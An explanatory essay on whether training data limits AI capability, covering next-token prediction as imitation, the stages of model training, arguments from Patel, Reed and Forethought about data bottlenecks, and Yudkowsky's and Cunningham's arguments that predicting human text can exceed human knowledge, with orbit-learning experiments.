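# Data bottlenecks in learning from human demonstrations

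## How a model learns from human examples

A data bottleneck is a limit on what an AI model can do that comes from its training data rather than its size or computing power. The leading AI models first learn by imitation, reproducing what people wrote or did. Some people conclude that a model is limited by how well its trainers can choose, collect, filter, commission or generate its training material, and that imitation will not take it far beyond the human performance in that material. Whether they are right depends on what imitation does mathematically and how much of modern training is imitation.

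### Prediction as imitation

A training example pairs a situation with the response a model should give in it. For a language model, the situation is a stretch of text and the response is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the response to "The" is "capital", the response to "The capital" is "of", and so on. Nobody has to label these examples because the text already contains the next token, so developers can use trillions of tokens. In this method, called next-token prediction, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

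Engineers who work on robots and self-driving cars call the same method behavioural cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the most widely used way to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Each recording, called a demonstration, shows the situations an expert, such as a driver, faced and the actions they took. A model then learns to predict the action from the situation. The process never uses a score. The data show that the driver turned the wheel left, but not whether turning left was a good idea.

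*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to append that token to the text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. So a model that assigns the right probability to every next token also assigns the right probability to whole passages. Theorems about behavioural cloning therefore apply to imitating writers as well as drivers.

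### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write this loss as the average, over examples drawn from the training data, of the negative log of the probability the model gave to each example. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote.

Suppose 100 people answer the same question, and 70 write A while 30 write B. The model has to settle on a probability q for A, and its loss is

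L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, so the ideal imitator answers A 70% of the time. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.611. A model that splits its probability evenly between the answers has a loss of 0.693. Putting 90% on A raises the loss to 0.765, and putting 99% on A raises it to 1.389.

The result holds for any set of answers. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, 2026). The entropy measures how much the people disagree (0.611 in the example), and no model can reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's, and it is zero only when the two match. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes log loss as a coverage metric because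 a model gets a low loss only by giving weight to everything in the data, including minority answers.

The formula does not take correctness into account. The ideal imitator answers A seven times out of ten and B three times out of ten, whichever is right, although anyone who saw the tally would choose A. (Software can favour the likelier answers when it draws from the model, which is called sampling at low temperature, but that is a choice about how to use the model and not part of the loss.) On any given question, an exact copy is therefore right as often as its sources are on average.

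Real models only approximate this ideal. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, but they argue that the loss pushes models towards calibration. In their example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which they reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that the mathematics describes large models, though calibration is a weaker property than a match, since a model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over every possible text would pass the test that Kalai and colleagues use.

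### The stages of training

Developers now usually train a model in three stages: pre-training on a massive general corpus, supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning against a reward (*Controllable AI*, 2026).

Pre-training is next-token prediction at scale, and the open record of one family of models suggests that it involves more human judgement than it appears to. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every dataset and intermediate version of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. They removed duplicates, added text extracted from academic PDFs, decided how much of each source to include, and repeated some of the better documents, which left a mix of about 6 trillion tokens. The next stage, called midtraining, used a further 100 billion tokens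 aimed at code, mathematics and general knowledge. To compare candidate mixes, they trained small models and scored them on a suite of benchmarks they had assembled, so their view of what was worth measuring also shaped the data.

Other developers make similar choices. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training on 20 trillion tokens in two phases, with a mix that favours diversity for the first 15 trillion and quality for the last 5 trillion. Web pages, some filtered and some machine-written, fall from about 49% of the mix to about 38% between the phases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is much less specific. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model. Both developers use machine-written data, so even the first stage of training no longer consists purely of copying people.

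Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but trains the model on demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants, such as a question with a good answer or a task with the steps that complete it. *Controllable AI* takes the view that this stage mostly draws out and formats ability the model already has. People decide which tasks to include and what counts as a good response, but they no longer write all the responses. For example, the fine-tuning set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 includes synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation. Ettinger and colleagues then add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to select preferred responses and attack its models in tests.

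In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating examples, and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well. The aim is to maximise the average reward R(x) over outputs x from the model, whereas imitation minimises the cross-entropy loss averaged over examples from the data. The reward can come from human preferences or from a verifier, which is a program, proof checker, game rule or grader that establishes whether an attempt succeeded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) associates verifier rewards with tasks that have factually correct answers, such as mathematics and code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses them because a program could run an unambiguous check for every prompt in its training. It rejects the alternative, a second model trained to predict what people would approve of, out of concern that this model's errors would swamp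 the signal.

A training environment consists of a task and a verifier. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), each task is a real software problem. The model has up to 200 turns to work on it, then a script tests the result and gives a reward based on whether it passes. Before training, the developers had the model try the tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard for it. If every attempt at a task passes or every attempt fails, the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Developers now use environments in large numbers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent on roughly 120,000 of them.

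This process also needs people to pick the tasks, write the tests and make sure that the tests measure what they should. Leading developers' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several of these developers, told the magazine that the supply of human experts limits the work. He has an interest in saying so, since he sells that expertise, but he also sees the problem more closely than most people do.

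Imitation still took up most of the training time for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. Pre-training and its extensions took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about 9, part of which was also imitation. This was a fairly small model from 2025, and developers who run reinforcement learning across 100,000 or more environments may well divide their time differently.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

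"Not enough data" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, usefully distinguishes them.

Data quantity is how much data there is of a kind the developer already has. For example, adding more Wikipedia articles to a dataset that already includes some increases its quantity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

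Data quality is how well the examples show a skill. Replacing students' attempts at hard mathematics problems with experts' step-by-step solutions raises quality, and so does deleting the worst attempts. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for roughly the level of the best data that human experts and their products can supply.

Data coverage is the range of skills and situations in a dataset. Forethought gives the example of a dataset with many finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. Adding a million more finished spreadsheets would increase the amount of data but not its coverage, unless the AI being trained can work out from them how they were built.

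NVIDIA's engineers tested the effect of filling a gap in the training data. They continued training a smaller model for 100 billion tokens, and adding new legal datasets to the mix raised its average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of more than 100 legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. That is a large gain from a change in data alone, but I would not attribute all of it to knowledge of law.

One of the added datasets has LegalBench in its name, and several others contain narrow classification questions like those in benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from practice with the question format.

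### Three claims that can come apart

The view that a model inherits its trainers' ability to construct datasets depends on several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most basic bottleneck is the content of the data, which limits what a model can do. If nothing in the data relates to a skill, even indirectly, lowering the loss doesn't push the model to learn it.

A separate claim is that complex patterns need more data. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. A model that used the previous eight words would have the information it needs. But each extra word multiplies the number of distinct contexts, so the data needed to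 count them all grows exponentially. Modern neural networks avoid much of this growth by sharing what they learn across similar contexts, though how much remains is an experimental question.

The boldest claim is that imitation alone does not take a model far beyond human level. This claim requires more than the premise that data limits ability, though the two can sound alike.

Imitation learning does not require human demonstrators. Foster and colleagues stress that their "expert" can be any policy, including one that is not optimal, and in their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. A model that copied a superhuman chess program could beat every human player while staying within the limits of its data.

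Another premise, that a dataset shows no more than a person can do, can fail when the data pool many people's work. A pre-training corpus combines the work of a vast number of authors, none of whom knows all of its subjects. Pooling can matter within one subject too. Suppose the 100 people from the earlier example answer many questions and split 70 to 30 on each one. The majority is always right, and each person is right 70% of the time. A model that copies the split exactly also scores 70%, but always choosing the most common answer would score 100%. If the minority is always right instead, that method scores zero. The result depends on how the demonstrators' mistakes are spread and on how software draws answers from the model, and neither can be worked out from a limit set by the data.

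Even if imitation alone stops near human level, a model that then practises with a verifier might improve further, because each pass or fail gives it information that no demonstrator supplied.

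## The view that a model cannot outgrow the people who build its data

Even a model that learns by practice depends on people to choose its tasks and write most of the checks. Some researchers and commentators think this dependence on people holds AI back more than a shortage of computing power or new algorithms. Their argument runs like this:

1. A neural network learns the patterns its training data supports, and it can't learn a pattern of which the data gives no sign.
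2. Richer patterns, such as the steps of a long research project, need more data and better-chosen data.
3. Choosing that data takes knowledge of which examples and tasks will teach the skill.
4. People hold most of that knowledge.
5. So a model's ability follows the skill of the people who build its data, and AI systems won't improve themselves for long until they can build good datasets without help.

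The way developers build practice tasks fits this view. *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), by Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, gives the example of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. One engineer there spends a week on each environment to fix one failure in a leading model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and marking guides and explain their reasoning. He points to job listings for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files.

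Patel thinks reinforcement learning needs these experts too, because a model that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from those attempts. If its chance of success is one in a million, 1,000 attempts will all fail about 99.9% of the time. Expert demonstrations raise that chance enough for the model to start learning from practice.

### Evidence that data drives progress

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a 2016 essay for the website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross looked at six famous breakthroughs and asked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

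| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |
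| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He suggested that datasets had been the limiting factor, but six hand-picked cases can't establish that. Computers became far faster between the invention of the algorithms and the breakthroughs, and researchers tend to assemble a dataset when they think computers are fast enough to use it. A dataset and a breakthrough would therefore come close together even if hardware had been the constraint. The Atari "dataset" was also a collection of more than fifty games for the program to play, with no recordings of people playing them.

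Jack Morris extends the pattern to language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four advances, each of which let developers use a new source of data at scale: labelled images, web text, people's ratings of answers, and verifiers. He argues that the underlying methods mostly existed by the 1990s. He also describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival to the transformer, the standard design for language models, until it performed about as well on the same data. Morris takes this as a hint that a dataset puts an upper bound on what any model can learn from it. The evidence for that is weak, since both designs may have missed much of the same information.

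Beren Millidge uses more recent models to make the case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he credits to a larger dataset aimed at the tasks developers measure. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

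For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han took one model design and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tested, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

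This is the best direct evidence for the thesis, though Patel and Han acknowledge its limits. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. By their count of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took roughly 100,000 times as many. Large models have more capacity to absorb mediocre text, so careful filtering may help them less. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on an older set of web pages popular on Reddit, probably because the benchmarks test little of what the Pile adds. Patel and Han also left out expert demonstrations and training environments, which matter most to the argument about builders' skill.

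Small experiments may understate the value of better designs as well. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI still gives better data much of the credit, but doubts that either explanation fully accounts for the measured rate of progress.

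Patel also argues indirectly, from the fact that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks the lag is short because of distillation, in which developers copy a rival's data by training on its model's answers. They can't copy training tricks that way, so he infers that the tricks matter less than data. But tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. And if distillation does explain the short lag, it complicates the claim that a model inherits its builders' skill, because a company that copies a rival's outputs benefits from data work it may not know how to do.

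### Work that leaves no record

Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have little for their models to practise on outside a few fields. For most work, such as closing an investment round, the available text consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps people took. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the main exception because the work itself is text, and programmers leave it on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

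A common reply is that better algorithms will improve sample efficiency, so a learner will need less data to reach a given level of skill. Reed answers that this doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. If a skill takes a million examples to learn, a thousandfold improvement cuts that to a thousand, but a developer with no examples still can't train a model to do it. He asks how far AI coding would have come, with today's talent and computing power, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most kinds of work now lack a comparable source of data.

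A founder closing her first investment round has usually never seen a recording of one, so she relies on advice and on skills from other conversations. If models can transfer skills in the same way, they have a good deal of relevant data even without recordings of the task itself. Reed doubts that they can, because developers keep building environments for one skill after another, but he calls his claim about what companies lack "partly a guess".

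He also considers whether AI researchers working inside a data centre could simulate the missing practice. His first worry is that they couldn't tell whether a model was getting better at the real task. He notes that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

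Reed's more speculative worry is that some data doesn't exist until a market has reacted. People reveal their preferences about a new product only by buying it or not buying it. Reed links this to the economist Friedrich Hayek and concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce the missing information. That may go too far, because companies already forecast demand from past sales with some success. His point is therefore strongest for products and situations unlike anything in past data.

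A model that kept learning after its release could pick up missing skills on the job. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning algorithm does this best. He expects AI systems to get most of the data they need by working in the economy, or in parts of it that AI companies rebuild for themselves.

### What a model inherits

"Inherits" can mean two things in this argument. A model might inherit its demonstrators' skill and end up able to do roughly what they can. Or it might inherit the benefit of its builders' skill at setting up a source of data, and could learn more from that source than the builders know.

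Suppose a teacher can differentiate functions but can't integrate them. She can still make correct examples of integration by working backwards. Differentiation follows fixed rules, so she writes a short program that picks a function, such as x² sin x, and works out its derivative, 2x sin x + x² cos x. The program stores the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. A model that learns from a million of these examples could become much better at integration than she is.

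*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that one information-theoretic case for this view fails for real learners because it assumes unlimited computing power. The case rests on the fact that applying a fixed procedure f to data X can't increase its entropy, here a measure of the information in it: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). This seems to imply that nobody can get more out of a training process than people put in. The paper's counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm take little space to write down, yet the finished network is large and plays better than any person. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out every good move from the rules, but a real learner can't, so the results of that computation are worth learning from.

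The other example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Shapes form that move and collide in predictable ways. A learner with limited computing power can't run the rules forward indefinitely, so it does better by learning which kinds of shapes form and how they behave, although none of this is stated in the rules.

Finzi and colleagues use the term "epiplexity" for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can create this structure, but doesn't always. A good pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from noise, so a model would learn nothing from it. Builders therefore need to find a process that produces learnable structure, and Finzi and colleagues caution that even this structure may be irrelevant to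 a given task.

So people's own ability at a task doesn't limit what they can teach a model to do. Their skill at building data sources might still limit it, but this claim risks ruling nothing out, because someone can always credit a model's achievements to its builders having set up a good source of data. To rule anything out, the claim has to identify sources that people can't build.

Self-play might provide a source of training data that never runs out. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) examines training in which one model proposes tasks and another solves them. In its preliminary experiments, stronger proposers tended to write tasks with more learnable information, though increasing the proposer's capacity alone could have the opposite effect. The improvement did not last without a mechanism to maintain the supply of learnable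 information. This is a problem for a system running without human involvement, but people can intervene by changing the tasks.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI could progress beyond human level, discusses Lerchner's "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, which holds that models that learn from human writing can recombine human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The report considers it highly improbable that a model with as much training text as today's models, all of it limited to pre-Newtonian science, could reason its way to general relativity. That is plausible, but no scholar of that time could have done it either. People needed centuries of new mathematics and experiments, so a fair comparison would let the model run experiments too.

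The more serious difficulty is judging success. *From AGI to ASI* lists as an open problem how to design feedback that measures general ability and still works once models surpass people. A teacher who can't integrate can still check any answer by differentiating it, but nobody can check a ten-year business plan so easily. The claim that builders' skill limits a model would therefore be undermined if models improved rapidly at tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor check.

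### A ceiling or a delay

The strong form of the view is that a model's ability will stop rising at some level. The weak form is that a model can gain each new ability only after someone builds or gathers the data for it.

Whether a shortage of data puts a ceiling on progress or only makes it harder depends on how well other inputs can replace data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point about bottlenecks in general. As an illustration, suppose progress depends on computing power C and data D. If progress equals the smaller of the two, min(C, D), extra computing power is useless once data runs short. If progress equals √(C × D), four times the computing power still doubles progress with the same data, so progress can continue but takes more computing power than it would with more data.

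The integration example turns computing power into data, so computing power can clearly substitute for some human input. *From AGI to ASI* similarly suggests that the wider data supply might grow with computing power, through simulations, practice and machine-written data, which would make data "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". Substitution fails in Reed's market example, because a developer can't get customers' reactions by adding chips.

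Research on self-training doesn't establish such a limit either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes sceptics' arguments that models get worse when they train themselves without any outside signal, and that current systems lack the judgement to pick the right research problems. But it points out that none of these results limits what self-improvement can achieve under human direction, which is how leading developers work now.

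The argument's conclusion applies only until AI systems can build good datasets. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could have found many past improvements in pre-training data by training models on different mixes and keeping whichever worked best. Olmo 3's developers compared candidate mixes in much the same way. For choices like these, experiments can replace much of the human knowledge that the argument relies on, but they can't select data that nobody has collected.

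The weak form is therefore much easier to defend, and Reed holds it. He does not think superintelligence is impossible. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt to use them would fail, and such setbacks could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. Forethought also expects a delay, but a fairly minor one. The delay will vary enormously between tasks. A model can retry a failed coding problem within minutes, but learning which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years, according to Transformer.

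## The view that predicting people can teach more than people know

Reed and Patel treat training data mainly as a record of what people can do. Much of it also records things that happened, such as eclipses, election results and blood tests. A person can report an eclipse without being able to predict one, but a model can lower its loss on the report only by getting better at predicting its contents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, conclude that learning to predict human writing could in principle teach a model things that none of the writers knew.

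### Brahe's journal

Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who measured the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind his measurements. Johannes Kepler later used those measurements to show that planets move in ellipses, which inspired Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation.

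A hypothetical model has been trained only on texts written up to 1601, none of which mention Brahe, and must predict each entry in his journal. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but sometimes it appears to reverse direction. If the model had learned only how Brahe wrote, it would get the format of an entry right but not the position of Mars. To predict the position, it would need some method of working out where Mars will be.

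The loss function from earlier shows how large the reward is. Suppose Brahe writes each position to the nearest sixtieth of a degree. A model that can only narrow Mars down to a ten-degree stretch of sky has 600 equally likely values to choose from, so its loss on the entry is log 600, or about 6.4. A model that can narrow it down to ten values has a loss of about 2.3. Brahe's understanding doesn't enter into this calculation, because he only records where Mars is.

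### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023) made the general argument two years before the book, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He thinks predicting all the text on the internet can clearly take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "2021, 43, 47". The writer picks two primes and multiplies them, but the model sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. The teacher who writes integration problems by differentiating uses the same trick.

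Ordinary writing contains milder versions of this. Scientists write the results section after seeing the results, and doctors write down a scan's findings after the scan. Authors also spend hours on text that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same point to argue against the common belief that a model can't become more capable than the smartest human authors.

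Some text also contains the output of processes that already surpass people, such as games between chess engines. This case is easier than Brahe's because the games demonstrate the skill directly, while nothing in his journal demonstrates how to predict Mars.

Yudkowsky says that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, obviously won't factor large products of prime numbers, although the loss would reward it for doing so. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a model will come close to its training target, even if human ability doesn't limit that target.

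Critics in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to his stronger claim, that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", because a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. No person could perfectly predict the signals from a human retina either, yet people get by with brains that do it only moderately well. One defender of the post agreed that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but said that the post's argument needs only the weaker claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement past human level. That weaker claim is correct and removes one argument for a ceiling, but it can't be used to predict how far any real model will get.

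### Cunningham's five mechanisms

The economist Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, tried to say how an imitator might actually get ahead. He derived five mechanisms from a simple model of people and computers answering questions:

1. Noise: people's answers vary, and a model that gives the average answer avoids some of their errors.
2. Specialisation: people tend to write about what they know, so a model can sound like a different expert on each subject.
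3. Interpolation: a model can combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.
4. Priors: a model may start with different assumptions about which patterns are likely, and so find a pattern that people missed in the same observations.
5. Tacit knowledge: people can often judge something correctly without being able to explain or produce it, and a model that learns their judgements can put them to new uses.

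Which of these mechanisms matter depends on what "superhuman" means. Cunningham compares a model's average squared error with that of four benchmarks: the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, and whichever person does best on each question. He thinks noise and specialisation can easily be enough for a model to beat the first three. To beat the fourth, a model needs one of the other mechanisms, such as superior priors, which Brahe's journal illustrates.

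His examples of these were weak. For interpolation, he notes that GPT-3 wrote fairly good Catalan after seeing 35 million words of it, about 0.02% of its training data, which suggests that it could answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. For priors, he cites research from the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements, but he knew of no clear case involving a language model. For tacit knowledge, he cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he warns that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

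Cunningham concluded that "the evidence is unclear", partly because many benchmarks use human answers as the truth. A model that improved on the human answer would lose marks on such a test. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares note that models have since done new mathematics and outperformed human mathematicians in some ways. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But leading models are now also trained with verifiers, so their successes can't show what prediction alone would have achieved.

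### People and models guess the next word

Language models surpassed people years ago at next-token prediction, the task the models are trained on. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people read a passage of web text and guessed each next token before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people each spent roughly five hours making more than 500 guesses and still scored between 26% and 32%.

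Part of the gap arose because people aren't used to guessing fragments of words, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people estimated which of two tokens had come next, and they did worse than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute some of that result to people being bad at stating probabilities, so the first experiment is more convincing.

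GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting text when it was plainly worse at writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including details that don't affect the quality of the text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than a person, and that better prediction doesn't rule out poor planning.

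### A good predictor still writes down the mistakes

As the 70-to-30 example showed, an exact copy of people's answers is wrong as often as they are. Predicting a pupil who sometimes forgets to carry the one may still require a better understanding of addition than the pupil has, because the model has to account for both the right answer and how the mistake arises.

Yudkowsky compares a model trained to predict people to an actress who plays a person well enough to reproduce their errors without being as error-prone herself. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a model's ability from its ordinary output, but a user who wants correct sums gains nothing from ability that the model doesn't use in its answers.

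Cunningham shows how a user might draw knowledge out of a model that people don't have themselves. Suppose a model has found a pattern in the motion of Venus that astronomers missed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give an astronomer's answer, since that is what usually follows such questions. If given a sentence that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should give its own forecast, since the next words in such a sentence report an actual observation. This works when people know which kind of record to ask for and when such records exist. For example, there are no recorded outcomes for a research plan that nobody has tried. Further training can also change which answers a model gives, but then the result no longer comes from imitation alone.

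### Training may not find the law

Predicting Brahe's journal better would barely lower a model's average loss. If a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's, contained 10,000 entries on Mars, reducing the loss on each from 6.4 to 2.3 would lower the average loss per token by about seven billionths. The same insight would help predict almanacs and other astronomers' notes, so the total reduction would be larger, but the loss would still be far easier to lower on other text.

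Researchers can avoid this by training only on orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws. They wrote each system as a sequence of coordinates, divided each axis into 7,000 bins to make tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error) on solar systems that weren't in its training data. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that planets don't move.

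They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. They trained it further to output forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger test on thousands of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's predicted forces. Five samples gave five different nonsensical formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

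The model did predict where planets go, as the Brahe example requires, but it learned from millions of noiseless orbits, while Brahe had a handful of planets and imperfect instruments. It lacked knowledge it could carry over to a new problem, which is what would make a superhuman predictor useful as a scientist. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite orbital studies as a sign that current models are "not quite there yet".

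Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello sometimes reconstructed the wrong board but exactly the right set of legal moves. It had kept the information it needed to predict the next token and lost some of the rest. Training on the transcripts still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained on them learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

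They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law had presumably appeared many times in all three models' training data. This was a small test on models from the first half of 2025, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces.

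### Later work on orbits

Part of the failure came from dividing space into bins, because a model then has to learn the layout of space from data, including that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined Vafa's trained model and found that its internal map turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. They trained new models on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each received. With 100 positions, a model encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999.

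So a transformer can represent Newton's force. But the model that was given 100 positions, and had in effect learned Kepler's ellipses, made better long-range predictions than the model that had learned the force. This is a problem for the prediction argument, because in this set-up the model with the lower loss had learned the shallower theory. Liu and colleagues got the deeper one by restricting the model's input, and they chose the restriction because they knew that Newton's laws need only two recent positions. Their test was also easier than Vafa's because every orbit had the same sun, so the model never had to separate the effect of mass from that of distance.

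In some cases, even a superintelligent predictor couldn't find the physical law behind its data, because the data doesn't cover conditions where the possible laws give different predictions. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1. A pull that weakens as 1/r² and a pull that grows in proportion to r both have strength 1 there, so they produce exactly the same orbit. At distance 2, their strengths are 0.25 and 2, respectively. A model that has seen only the circle can predict it perfectly with either law, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

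A model's design also affects what it learns. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied models that predict the steps of a walker on a grid. A transformer computed the walker's situation in a separate stage, then used it to predict the next step. Recurrent networks, an older design, reached the same ideal loss without that stage. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a model that predicts abstract features instead of tokens recovered Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and its frequency, with an exponent of −1.4991 (the true value is −1.5). Its developers did not need to label any physical quantities, but they knew which relation to look for.

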